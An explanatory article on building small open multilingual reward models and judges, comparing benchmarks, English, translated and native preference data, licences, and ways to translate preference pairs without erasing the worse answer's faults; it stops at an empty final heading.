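# Training small open multilingual reward models as an alternative to large proprietary judges

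## Reward models, judges and the gap between English and other languages

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how well they match what people prefer. Developers use these scores to rank answers, pick the best of several, and train language models. Most reward models, and most of their training data, are in English. Developers working in languages such as Basque or Hindi have therefore often paid to use a large company's model for scoring. The alternative is a small open model, with weights that anyone can download, fine-tuned mostly on preference data machine-translated from English.

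Developers train reward models on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes new answers, and an optimiser adjusts it towards the ones to which the reward model gives high scores. The optimiser uses only those scores in this last step, so the reward model's errors pass into the language model.

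A reward model is also useful without any further training, as in best-of-n selection, where a developer generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on preference pairs, so it doesn't need a reward model during training, but developers often use one beforehand to decide which answer in each pair to label as chosen.

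### Scalar reward models and judges

A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer and no explanation. According to Lambert, developers usually build one by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a score. The base model is the existing open model that a developer fine-tunes into a reward model.

The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 40 and 39. Training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones.

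A judge is a language model that writes an assessment and ends with a score or a choice between answers. It usually works from a rubric, the written criteria for scoring an answer. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, give their judge a prompt and an answer in a language such as Telugu, together with a rubric and a reference answer in English. The judge writes feedback in English, then a score from 1 to 5. They made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Small judges like this are often trained to reproduce the written judgements of a larger model, called the teacher model.

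Judges either score a single answer or pick the better of two, formats that *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) calls direct assessment and pairwise ranking. Pairwise ranking is enough for labelling preference pairs, but a team comparing this month's model with last month's will usually want scores. There is also some evidence that the format affects the judge's errors. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) cites earlier work in which pairwise comparison amplified a judge's bias towards long or authoritative-sounding answers. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so two answers can be compared by subtracting one score from the other.

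A developer can give a judge a new rubric without retraining it and can read its reasoning, but has to wait for the judge to generate that reasoning. A scalar reward model processes the text once and returns a number that reflects the preferences in its training pairs.

Models trained with DPO do not quite fit this division, because they can serve as scalar reward models without the extra layer. Their score is based on how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the same model before DPO. Researchers often test them alongside purpose-built reward models.

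### Why developers paid for proprietary judges

A proprietary judge is a model whose weights are unpublished and which developers can use only through a company's paid service. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the usual choice, and there was good reason to use it for English. In *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of human raters, compared with 0.45 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Anthropic's Claude and 0.29 for ROUGE-L, an older metric that counts overlapping words. The remaining option, human rating, is slow and expensive. Doddapaneni and colleagues add that non-experts increasingly rely on surface impressions as the answers get more sophisticated.

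Researchers then began using language models as judges in other languages faster than evidence accumulated that this works. A survey of computational linguistics, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), started from 650 papers that mention language models as judges and found only 33 that use one in multilingual work or work on low-resource languages, which have little text in the data used to train current models. The survey lists 26 of the 33 as using one of OpenAI's GPT models. Many relied on a single judge, and the survey found that they tended to trust its verdicts in languages where nobody had compared them with human ratings.

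*Prometheus* (2023), an early attempt at an open judge, gives the standard objections to proprietary judges as "prohibitive costs, uncontrolled versioning, and close-source nature". Price matters most to developers who score many answers, since training can require a judgement on every answer the model generates. Versioning is a less obvious problem. If the company changes the model behind a name, scores may rise because the answers are better or because the judge is more lenient, and if it withdraws the old version, nobody can rerun the comparison to find out which. Closed weights also leave developers little room to adapt the judge to a language it handles badly. Zubiaga and colleagues object to the effect on research as a whole, because results become hard to reproduce and out of reach for groups without the budget.

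None of this shows that a small open model would do better. A developer could reasonably accept the price of a proprietary judge if it were the only one that worked outside English, and until 2024 nobody had tested whether that was true across many languages.

### The drop from English

English already had a test. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, collected 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer that people had verified. The items fall into four categories:

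- Chat has ordinary open-ended requests.
- Chat Hard has trick questions and rejected answers that look good but miss the instruction.
- Safety rewards refusing dangerous requests, and also not refusing harmless ones that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning sets correct code and mathematics against versions with errors.

A reward model wins an item if it scores the chosen answer higher. The result is an accuracy, and guessing gives 50%.

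Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, translated this test into 23 languages with Google Translate. They removed items that make sense only in English, such as a request for rhymes with "moon". Judging by the category totals, they removed 116 items, all but five from the two chat categories, leaving 2,869 per language. They also added a task, choosing the better of two translations, with 800 pairs between English and German or Chinese that human translators had rated.

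Every model scored lower on the translated test than on the English one. Judges lost 3% on average and 6% at worst. Scalar reward models and DPO-trained models both lost more than 8% on average and more than 13% at worst. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the 23 models, averaged over all languages and in each model's weakest and strongest language.

| Model | Kind | Average | Weakest language | Strongest language |
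|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Proprietary judge | 83.5 | Persian, 81.9 | French, 85.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open judge | 76.6 | Korean, 74.3 | Dutch and Portuguese, 77.8 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 76.2 | Hebrew, 64.0 | Spanish, 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open judge | 75.5 | Korean, 73.2 | French, 77.6 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO-trained | 68.1 | Persian, 57.5 | German, 73.6 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Scalar | 66.9 | Hindi, 56.3 | Portuguese, 75.2 |
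| Llama 3.1 8B | Open judge | 63.8 | Turkish, 59.9 | French, 67.6 |

Judges' scores vary less from one language to the next than those of scalar reward models, but the averages in the table don't show that judges are better for multilingual work overall. A small judge can be mediocre in every language. Llama 3.1 8B, used as a judge without any training for it, scores 12 points below a scalar reward model of the same size and family. That scalar model also scores slightly higher than a judge with almost nine times as many parameters, but its performance is uneven, and its Spanish score is a poor guide to its Hebrew score. Tülu 2.5 is not far above chance in Hindi.

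The losses also depend on the task. Across the ten best models, the average drop was about 6 points in each of Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, but only about 2 in Reasoning, probably because translation leaves code and equations largely unchanged. The 8B scalar model lost 21 points in Chat, while GPT-4 Turbo lost less than 2.

Gureja and colleagues then looked at what makes a language hard for the models. Accuracy tended to rise with a language's resources, measured on a published scale of how much text and data each language has. Models did best in Latin and Cyrillic scripts, at close to 67.5%. Among language families, Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan scored about the same as those scripts, while Afro-Asiatic and Turkic scored around 62.5%. They name Portuguese as the easiest language (68.7%) and Arabic as the hardest (62.8%). Averaging their full table of models gives slightly different figures,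 with Portuguese at about 70% and Persian rather than Arabic lowest, at about 64%.

These factors overlap, and the study does not separate them. In the same table, however, Indonesian averages nearly 69% and Hindi 65%, even though Indonesian is a class lower on the resource scale. Indonesian uses Latin script and Hindi does not. Language family does not explain the difference either, since Hindi is Indo-European and Indonesian is not. Script, or something that goes with it, may therefore matter more than the amount of text, at least among languages that have a fair amount. M-RewardBench offers little evidence about lower-resource languages, because it classes all its languages as high- or mid-resource.

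Translation quality had a smaller effect. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, an open model they regard as weaker, to translate the test, accuracy was 1 to 3% lower. This result doesn't show whether a better translator also makes better training data.

Scores could also drop on a translated test because translation had made some labels wrong, so that the "chosen" answer was no longer the better one. To check this, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish marked their own preferences on a sample. They agreed with the original labels on 80 to 87% of items at first, and on 94 to 98% after the researchers had filtered the items, discussed disagreements with the annotators and corrected labels. Because of those discussions, the second figure is not an independent check, but it makes widespread label errors unlikely in these three languages.

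Newer base models have since raised scores on M-RewardBench, which remains the commonly used benchmark. All of its text is translated, so it contains translationese, the recognisable traces that translation leaves in a text. It may also be affected by self-translation bias, in which a reward model tends to score highest on a test produced by the same translator as its training data.

### Native data, low-resource languages and scores from 1 to 5

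Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) built *MM-EVAL* mostly from native data, meaning text written or generated directly in a language, largely to avoid wholesale translation. The test has 4,981 items in up to 18 languages, depending on the category. Each Reasoning item pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, both generated in the language of the question. Chat items come from conversations that people wrote and ranked. Two categories have no counterpart in RewardBench. Linguistics has questions about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order, and Language Hallucination pairs a clean answer with one that contains stray words from other languages. But Google Translate produced the prompts and the unsafe answers in the Safety category, and the maths questions come from a translated set.

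MM-Eval also covers languages that M-RewardBench leaves out, such as Swahili, Basque and Galician. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% below English in Linguistics and 18.4% below it in Safety. In Reasoning, accuracy was higher in low-resource languages than in English. Son and colleagues attribute this to the model they used to write the wrong solutions, which made cruder mistakes in those languages that were easier to spot.

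A separate part of the test uses the same reading-comprehension exercises in 122 languages, each in an intact and a scrambled version. In languages with fewer resources, the scores for the two versions are closer together because good answers lose points and bad ones gain them. Prometheus 2, the open judge from Kim and colleagues, gave one exercise 5 points in English, and its explanation described the question as clear and focused. The same exercise in Malayalam got 1 point because the question was supposedly disconnected from the passage. This failure is more worrying than a lower average, since the written assessment reads just as confidently in both cases.

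All three of these benchmarks report mainly how often a model picks the better of two answers. Judges that give a score from 1 to 5 need a test with known scores. RECON, which Doddapaneni and colleagues published with their judge, has 500 human-written prompts in Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a rubric and then an answer meant to deserve a particular score, and the researchers checked both by hand. People translated the prompts and corrected GPT-4o's translations of the answers, with instructions to keep the mistakes in the bad ones. The "true" score in RECON is the score the answer was written to deserve, confirmed by a human reader, rather than an independent human rating.

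FLASK, by Ye and colleagues, draws 1,740 English items from 122 existing datasets and defines 12 skills, including factuality, logical correctness and conciseness. Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5 on each skill its prompt calls for. Human raters scored four models' answers to 200 of the items.

Zubiaga and colleagues translated both tests into Spanish and Basque. They use RECON as the in-domain test for their judges, since its makers produced it in the same way as the training data, and FLASK, which was made differently, as the out-of-domain test. Their version of FLASK has 2,000 items with three human scores each, presumably taken from the part that people had rated. Professional translators corrected the RECON translations, while the FLASK translations are uncorrected machine output.

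## Choosing training data: English, translated or written in the language

A developer who wants to score answers in Korean will find plenty of English preference pairs and very few Korean ones. The cheapest option is to train on the English pairs and rely on the base model's existing ability in Korean. Another is to machine-translate the pairs and train on the translations, with or without the English originals. A third is to look for data originally written in Korean, by people or by a large language model. Researchers have compared most of these options, but rarely on the same kind of model or with the same test, and their results partly conflict.

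### English data alone

English-only training depends on cross-lingual transfer, a model's ability to use in one language what it learned in another. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, measured how well reward models transfer. They trained a separate reward model on human ratings in each of several languages, then used it to improve a language model that wrote in a different one. For summarisation, they used ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese and a base model of 3.7 billion parameters. For open-ended dialogue, they used preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian. They applied the reward models through best-of-n selection and, for summaries, also through reinforcement learning, which trains the writing model towards answers that score well. People and large language models compared the results with answers from the same writing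 model without a reward model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

Reward models from another language generally helped, and in the best pairings human raters preferred the resulting answers more than 70% of the time. As an alternative, Wu and colleagues translated the ratings data into the target language with Google Translate and trained a new reward model on it. Across the 30 pairings of different languages in summarisation with best-of-n selection, reward models from another language had an average win rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.5% for those trained on translations. The difference is small, but a developer has to repeat the translation and training for every new language, while one English reward model can be used for all of them.

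A reward model borrowed from another language sometimes worked better than one trained on human ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up accidental patterns from their training language, such as scoring certain words higher. A model writing in the same language can exploit these patterns, but one writing in another language rarely produces those words. They tried to predict the reward models' scores from word counts alone, and the prediction was slightly better when a reward model scored text in its own training language (an R² of 0.65 against 0.63). This is weak evidence for their explanation.

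English was usually among the best source languages. It also had the most summarisation ratings (14,031, against roughly 8,000 for each of the others), but the full ranking of source languages did not follow the amount of data. All the languages in the study have a fair amount of text available. Wu and colleagues expect transfer to be weaker where a good answer depends on culture.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, ran a more direct comparison on newer base models. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets and translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese with X-ALMA, an open translation model. They trained scalar reward models with 3 billion parameters, each on a single language, and tested them on translations of RewardBench. The table gives the average accuracy of models trained on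 English and of models trained on the test language.

| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, translated data | Llama 3.2 3B, English data | Qwen2.5 3B, translated data | Qwen2.5 3B, English data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

Models trained on English data scored higher on average in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6 points. In Chinese, however, they were 17 to 27 points better in Reasoning but 11 to 14 points worse in Chat, so the average would mislead a developer who mainly needs to rank everyday Chinese conversation.

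Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage of English to training that disturbs the base model less. They fed each model the same passages in all five languages and stacked the five internal vectors into a matrix. They then divided the largest singular value by the sum of all five, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ₅). This ratio is 1 if the vectors all point in the same direction, and 1/5 if they are equally long and at right angles to each other. A rise during training means that the model represents the languages less distinctly. English-trained models stayed closest to the base model and Korean-trained ones moved furthest from it. This is a correlation across a handful of models, so it does not show that representing the languages less distinctly caused the lower accuracy.

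One of their results fits the explanation from Wu and colleagues at least as well. The Llama model trained on Chinese translations scored 86.6 in Reasoning on the English test, so it could usually tell correct solutions from incorrect ones there. On the Chinese test it scored 52.6, close to chance and below the models trained on Spanish, Italian or Korean. Something in the Chinese text apparently misled the only model trained on similar text.

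The advantage of English training data also shrinks as the base model gets larger. With Qwen2.5 7B, training on Spanish translations gave 81.0 on the Spanish test, against 80.1 for English data. English data still beat Italian translations on the Italian test and Korean translations on the Korean test, but by less than a point. The model trained on Spanish did better on the Italian test than the models trained on English or Italian. A developer with a 7B base model therefore can't assume that the result for 3B models holds.

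In the published version, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) also used the 3B reward models to label training data for a 7B language model in each of the four languages. Labels from the English-trained reward model led to better results than labels from the target-language reward model in three of the languages, and the two tied in Chinese.

A later comparison in *mR3* (2025) gives contrary evidence. It includes R3, a series of judges trained only on English data, and mR3, a series trained on data in many languages. R3 led on the English RewardBench but fell behind on M-RewardBench, MM-Eval and a test of Indonesian preferences. The two series may also differ in other ways, but the result shows that a high score in English doesn't guarantee one in other languages, even with recent judges.

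### Translated and native data for judges

Hong and colleagues did not test data originally written in the target language, and their reward models were all scalar. The best evidence for judges comes from *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which introduced open judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, built on Qwen2.5. These judges can score a single answer or choose between two.

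Their starting point was the English training data of Prometheus 2, which GPT-4 had generated. To this they added native data in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, which they produced in four steps:

1. They took 1,000 rubrics from the English data and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write five prompts for each rubric, directly in the language.
2. Claude wrote five answers to each prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5, with written feedback in English.
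3. They combined answers with different scores into pairs, with the higher-scoring one as the better answer.
4. Claude wrote feedback on each pair, again in English.

The training data had 10,000 scoring items and 10,000 pairwise items per language. Claude was chosen over GPT-4o because its non-English text was more fluent. A further 80,000 items trained the judges to score translations between English and eight other languages.

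To compare native with translated data, Pombal and colleagues trained several versions of the 7B judge. They translated part of the English data into French, Portuguese and Chinese with Tower-v2, a translation model. Then they added either these translations or the same amount of native data in those languages to the English data. In a practical test, the judge picked the best of 30 answers to prompts in French, Chinese and Hindi. The last column of the table gives the expected win rate of the chosen answers over the writing model's default answers.

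| Training data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5 7B as released) | 66.1 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 55.9 |
| English | 64.6 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 61.4 |
| English and translations, 3 languages | 62.8 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 66.5 |
| English and native, 3 languages | 64.8 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| English and native, 5 languages | 66.2 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 66.1 |
| English and translation scoring | 67.5 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 59.7 |
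| Final mix | 69.7 | 77.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that native data is better than translated data. Judges trained on native data scored two points higher on MM-Eval, which is mostly native, but more than one point lower on M-RewardBench, which is translated. Training on translations may give a judge an advantage on a translated test, so a developer whose users write in the language themselves should give more weight to MM-Eval. However, adding native data in three languages gained only 0.2 points on MM-Eval over English alone, too small a difference to be meaningful. Adding either native or translated data helped considerably in picking answers.

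The translated items repeated content already in the English data, whereas the native items had new prompts and came from a different model. Some of the native data's advantage could therefore come from greater variety, and a developer who translated new English material might see a smaller gap.

On MM-Eval, the untouched base model (first row) did better than the judges trained on English alone or on English with three more languages. Fine-tuning clearly helped only when the data included translation scoring, which mostly improved the detection of stray words from another language. The final mix combines that data with native data in all five languages. The judge trained on it beat the base model by 3.6 points, which is the strongest argument for broad native data in this study, but it scored slightly below the base model on both versions of RewardBench.

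### Why translated data looked better for Hercule

These results conflict with those of Doddapaneni and colleagues for their judge, Hercule. They used GPT-4o to translate 100,000 English training items into each of Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu, and trained a separate 8B judge for each language. Native speakers checked 100 translations per language and rejected fewer than 5%.

The researchers measured agreement with the scores in RECON by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises large errors more than small ones. Hercule, which was trained on translated data, averaged 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the same base model trained on the English originals.

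Pombal and colleagues suspect the choice of test explains Hercule's success. Like Hercule's training data, RECON is translated and consists of scoring tasks. On MM-Eval, the best Hercule model scored 49%, no better than guessing, while Prometheus 2 7B, an English judge, scored 61%.

This criticism is partly fair. MM-Eval requires a choice between two answers, which Hercule was never trained to make, so its score there reflects the format as well as the language. When Pombal and colleagues had the judges give scores instead, Hercule beat the 7B English judge both at ranking literary translations and at picking the best of 30 answers. Doddapaneni and colleagues also ran a small check outside their translated data. Native speakers rated answers that three language models had written directly in Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu, and Hercule's scores correlated with these ratings more closely than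 GPT-4o's did in every language except Hindi. The check used only 100 answers per language and included no English-trained judge, so it is modest evidence that Hercule is a usable judge but does not show that translated data is better than English.

English data may also have done poorly on RECON because Hercule's input mixes English with another language, a combination absent from English-only training data. The English-trained judge scored 0.71 in French and 0.69 in German, but 0.39 in Urdu and 0.08 in Hindi. A lack of Hindi training data can't fully explain the Hindi score, because the judge trained on French scored 0.69 in Hindi. Training on any of the six non-English languages was enough to avoid such a low score. Even a little data in another language might therefore be worth including, though Doddapaneni and colleagues did not test how much is needed.

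Developers can leave part of the data in English, as Doddapaneni and colleagues did when they translated only the prompts and answers. Agreement fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73, when they also translated the reference answers into French. Translated references also take up more of the model's limited input in scripts such as Telugu. Pombal and colleagues report poor results from training on translated feedback.

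### English and its translation together

The studies of scalar reward models above compared English with translated data, but a developer who has translated the data can use both. Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, tried this in 2026 with a scalar reward model built on its own 31B language model, which is about four times the size of Hercule and at the upper edge of what counts as small. Yang's *Building a Strong Japanese Reward Model on PLaMo* is the company's own report of the experiment, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated it.

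The company started from English preference pairs that NVIDIA had released for commercial use and translated them into Japanese with its own translation model. It then trained one version of the reward model on the English pairs, one on the Japanese translations and one on every pair in both languages. It tested all three on a Japanese translation of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. To limit self-translation bias, Yang averaged the results over versions of the test from three different translators.

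Training on the translations alone cut English accuracy from 81.0 to 73.4. In Japanese, accuracy improved only on the test from the company's own translator, and there was no gain on average. Hong and colleagues had seen a similar loss on the English RewardBench, where their 3B Llama model fell from 90.0 to about 80 when they replaced English data with any of the four translations.

The mixture kept almost all of the English accuracy and was better in Japanese than English data alone. But the model sees each pair twice in the mixture, and Yang did not compare it with a model that saw the English pairs twice, so part of the gain could come from repetition.

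The final model, trained on about 81,000 pairs, scored 82.9 in Japanese. A 72B reward model from NVIDIA scored 82.6, and Yang treats the two as equal because the difference is within measurement noise. The strongest open reward model in the comparison scored 77.9, although its developers had selected its training data from a pool of 40 million pairs. In English, the NVIDIA model led by 82.6 to 80.9. Adding more data did not close such gaps, and accuracy eventually fell when the company combined up to seven sources of preference data. The balance between subject areas mattered more than the number of sources.

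It would be risky to assume the recipe works for every pair of languages. Wu and colleagues trained on English and German ratings together and found no noticeable improvement over English alone. However, their German data was not a translation of the English. They also wanted a reward model for other languages, whereas Preferred Networks added data in its target language.

### Human-annotated data and licences

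None of the translated or generated datasets records what speakers of a language prefer. For that, a developer needs human annotation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, is probably the largest open collection with a permissive licence. It has 40,476 pairs, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. At least three fluent speakers compared each pair, and the researchers removed pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed. Annotators had instructions to penalise answers in the wrong language.

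Coverage is uneven. Chinese accounts for 30% of the multilingual pairs, or about 2,400, while Japanese has around 560 and Indonesian around 170. Hindi, Arabic, Turkish and all low-resource languages are missing. Most of the 13 languages have too few pairs to train a reward model on that language alone, but enough to add to a larger training set or hold out for testing.

Wang and colleagues trained one scalar reward model on the English pairs and another on the multilingual ones, both with a 70B base model. The multilingual model was more accurate on RM-Bench, an English test (82.4% against 79.9%), though it had about a quarter as much training data. Answer length seems to explain the difference. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, the English model's accuracy fell by 25 points and the multilingual model's by 6. The English model was more accurate on JudgeBench, another English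 test (73.7% against 69.4%). A language model trained with the English model's scores also improved much more on general English tasks than one trained with the multilingual model's scores. A reward model trained on all the pairs was less accurate on each test than the better of the two separate models.

These results are weak evidence about the value of multilingual data itself. A different company recruited the annotators for the multilingual pairs, and the prompts came from an older and probably easier source, so the weaker effect of length may have nothing to do with language. Both tests are in English, so they don't show whether the multilingual model is better at judging Korean.

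*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) covers more languages but has less data for each, with 6,423 human-annotated pairs in 47 language varieties, or about 137 per variety. Annotators assessed how close each answer came to the quality expected of a native speaker, which a judge cannot learn from English data. Judges trained on these pairs improved substantially, but their ratings still sometimes differed from people's.

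A dataset's licence can rule it out regardless of its quality. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms of use may restrict commercial use of preference data labelled by GPT-4, including UltraFeedback, a widely used English set. They avoided the problem in their own data by taking answers only from models whose licences allow it, and by replacing the ChatGPT replies in the conversations they started from. Their dataset has a CC BY 4.0 licence, which permits commercial use with attribution. Yang chose NVIDIA's pairs because several of the strongest open datasets are licensed for research only.

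The judges in this section are harder to clear for commercial use. Hercule and M-Prometheus both rely on English data that GPT-4 wrote, and GPT-4o translated the data for Hercule. Doddapaneni and colleagues place their dataset under CC0, which waives their own rights, but OpenAI's terms may still restrict its use. A company that wants to sell a product built on such data should check the terms of every model that wrote, labelled or translated it.

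### Which data suits which case

English pairs alone are the sensible choice for a scalar reward model of around 3 billion parameters in a language that the base model handles well. They need no translation, and the controlled evidence favours them. The main exception is a product that depends on everyday chat in a language like Chinese. Its developer should compare the two kinds of data on chat items before deciding.

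Training on English pairs together with their translations is worth trying for models of about 7 billion parameters or more, especially for a single target language. The evidence comes mostly from one company and one language, so the developer should also train a model on the English pairs alone and keep the mixture only if the model trained on it scores higher on a test set from a different translator. Replacing the English pairs with translations is hard to justify at any size if the model also has to work in English.

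A judge needs some training data in languages other than English, particularly if it will read answers in one language and a rubric in another. Data that a strong language model writes directly in those languages is the better choice if the model's terms of use allow it to be used for training. Ideally, this data covers several languages and includes feedback in English. If the terms don't allow this, translated prompts and answers are a reasonable substitute, since they helped judges pick answers almost as much as native data did.

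Human-annotated pairs are most valuable where fluency or local taste decides which answer is better. A developer with only a few hundred will usually benefit more from using them as a test set than from adding them to tens of thousands of English pairs. For Basque or Swahili there may be no such pairs, and the comparisons here offer little guidance on what to train on instead.

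## Translating preference pairs without losing the preference

A developer who translates English preference pairs has to choose a translator, check the results and filter out the pairs that went wrong. Most of the usual advice on machine translation applies. The one large exception is that the worse answer in each pair has to remain worse after translation, even though developers build translation systems to produce good text.

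### Choosing a translator

The main choice is between a general language model and a dedicated service such as Google Translate. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, favour language models, partly because a developer can give them instructions. They cite a translation benchmark, WMT24++, on which leading models beat Google Translate and DeepL in every language pair. However, *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) reports that Google Translate did better than any general-purpose model on FLORES+, a test that covers 200 languages. Models have improved since, but for a low-resource language it is still worth translating the same hundred pairs with two or three systems and asking a native speaker to compare them.

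Some languages have a specialised model. Zubiaga and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to translate into Spanish and Latxa 70B, a version of the Llama model trained further on Basque, to translate into Basque.

Yukhymenko and colleagues recommend matching the translation method to the language. A single plain request is usually enough for German, Spanish or Hindi. For languages with fewer resources, they generate several candidate translations and have a model either merge them into one or rank them and correct the top-ranked one. Models tend to rank the candidates they see first higher, so the researchers repeat the ranking until each candidate has appeared once in every position.

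These methods improved translations of multiple-choice tests, where wrong options are usually wrong in content rather than badly written. They are riskier for preference pairs, because selecting or editing translations for quality may also improve the rejected answer. Yukhymenko and colleagues warn that even in a simple self-check, a model told to look for errors in a translation may invent some.

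### Keeping the worse answer worse

Preferred Networks ran into this problem when it translated its preference data into Japanese. According to Yang, the company first translated the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer in three separate calls. The Japanese was fluent, but a model that saw only the rejected answer tended to fix the faults that made it the worse answer. Separate calls also lost meaning. In one item, "bastard princess" was translated with the Japanese for "selfish" in one place and "buster" in another. When the model translated the whole item in one call, it used the correct word for a child of unmarried parents throughout.

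The company then translated the same RewardBench 2 items both ways and scored them with five reward models trained on neither version. All five were more accurate on the items translated in one call, by about three points on average.

This is good evidence that the single call preserves more of the difference between the answers, but it doesn't prove that the translation is more faithful. A translator that sees both answers might exaggerate the contrast, which would also raise accuracy. Yang reports no comparison of reward models trained on the two kinds of translation, so the effect on training is unknown. Still, translating the whole item costs little or nothing extra, so there seems to be no reason not to do it.

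Independent evidence suggests that language models correct errors in the text they translate. In *LLMs Are Zero-Shot Context-Aware Simultaneous Translators* (2024), Llama 3 and NLLB, a dedicated translation model, translated an automatic transcript of a speech into German. The transcript had "his bala" for Hezbollah and "innocence" for innocent people. Llama 3 silently corrected both mistakes, while NLLB translated them literally. Such corrections help in live interpreting, but in a preference pair they could remove the only reason for rejecting an answer.

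A developer can partly control this through the prompt. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) studied translations of social media posts full of misspellings, slang and swearing. They distinguish five ways to treat such features: correct them, copy them unchanged, replace them with an equivalent in the target language, omit them or censor them. Translation scores depended heavily on which treatment the instructions specified, and improved when the instructions matched the conventions of the human translations.

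The translation of a rejected answer should usually have faults equivalent to the original's, so the prompt should instruct the model to preserve errors, gaps, repetition and rudeness. Zubiaga and colleagues asked for "standard" Spanish or Basque in their prompt, which could lead the model to tidy up bad answers. It also seems wise to label the two answers A and B in random order, so that the translator can't tell from the labels which is supposed to be better.

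Translating the prompt and both answers together also prevents grammatical mismatches. Yukhymenko and colleagues found such mismatches in existing tests whose questions and answers were translated separately. In languages with gendered adjectives, an adjective's ending can reveal which option is correct. A preference pair could have a similar problem if only one answer addresses the user with the same formality as the prompt.

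### What damaged pairs do to the scores

Training a scalar reward model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. We can use this to estimate the damage from bad translations.

Suppose that in a group of similar pairs, the better answer should win with probability 0.9. With clean labels, the model learns a score gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. Now suppose that translation flips 10% of the labels, meaning that the answer marked as chosen is no longer the better one. The probability the model learns is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the gap falls to ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52. The same calculation for weaker and stronger preferences gives:

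| True probability | Gap with clean labels | Learned probability, 10% flipped | Gap, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.89 | 2.11 |

The learned gap shrinks most for clear preferences. With 10% of labels flipped, it can't exceed 2.20, however obvious the difference between the answers. Translation can also shrink the gap without reversing any preferences. If it makes the two answers equally good in 10% of pairs, the probability of 0.9 falls to 0.86 and the gap to 1.82.

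Flipped preferences are probably not spread evenly across the translated pairs. If they were, the reward model would still rank answers in the right order, given enough data. But a translator that corrects grammar ruins the pairs in which grammar decided the preference and leaves those about arithmetic intact, so the reward model would learn to give grammar less weight.

The 10% is only an illustration. Native speakers at first disputed more than 10% of the labels in M-RewardBench, but Gureja and colleagues found that most of these disputes were over when an answer should refuse a request. Translation itself probably reverses a much smaller share.

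Translation can change scores from 1 to 5 more easily than preferences, because a slight shift in tone can turn a 2 into a 3 without changing which of two texts is better. *MuRating* (2025) therefore used pairs to transfer English judgements of text quality to translated texts. Its method assumes that the probability of preferring one text over the other stays roughly the same after translation. Translating each field of a preference pair separately may violate that assumption.

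### Which parts to translate

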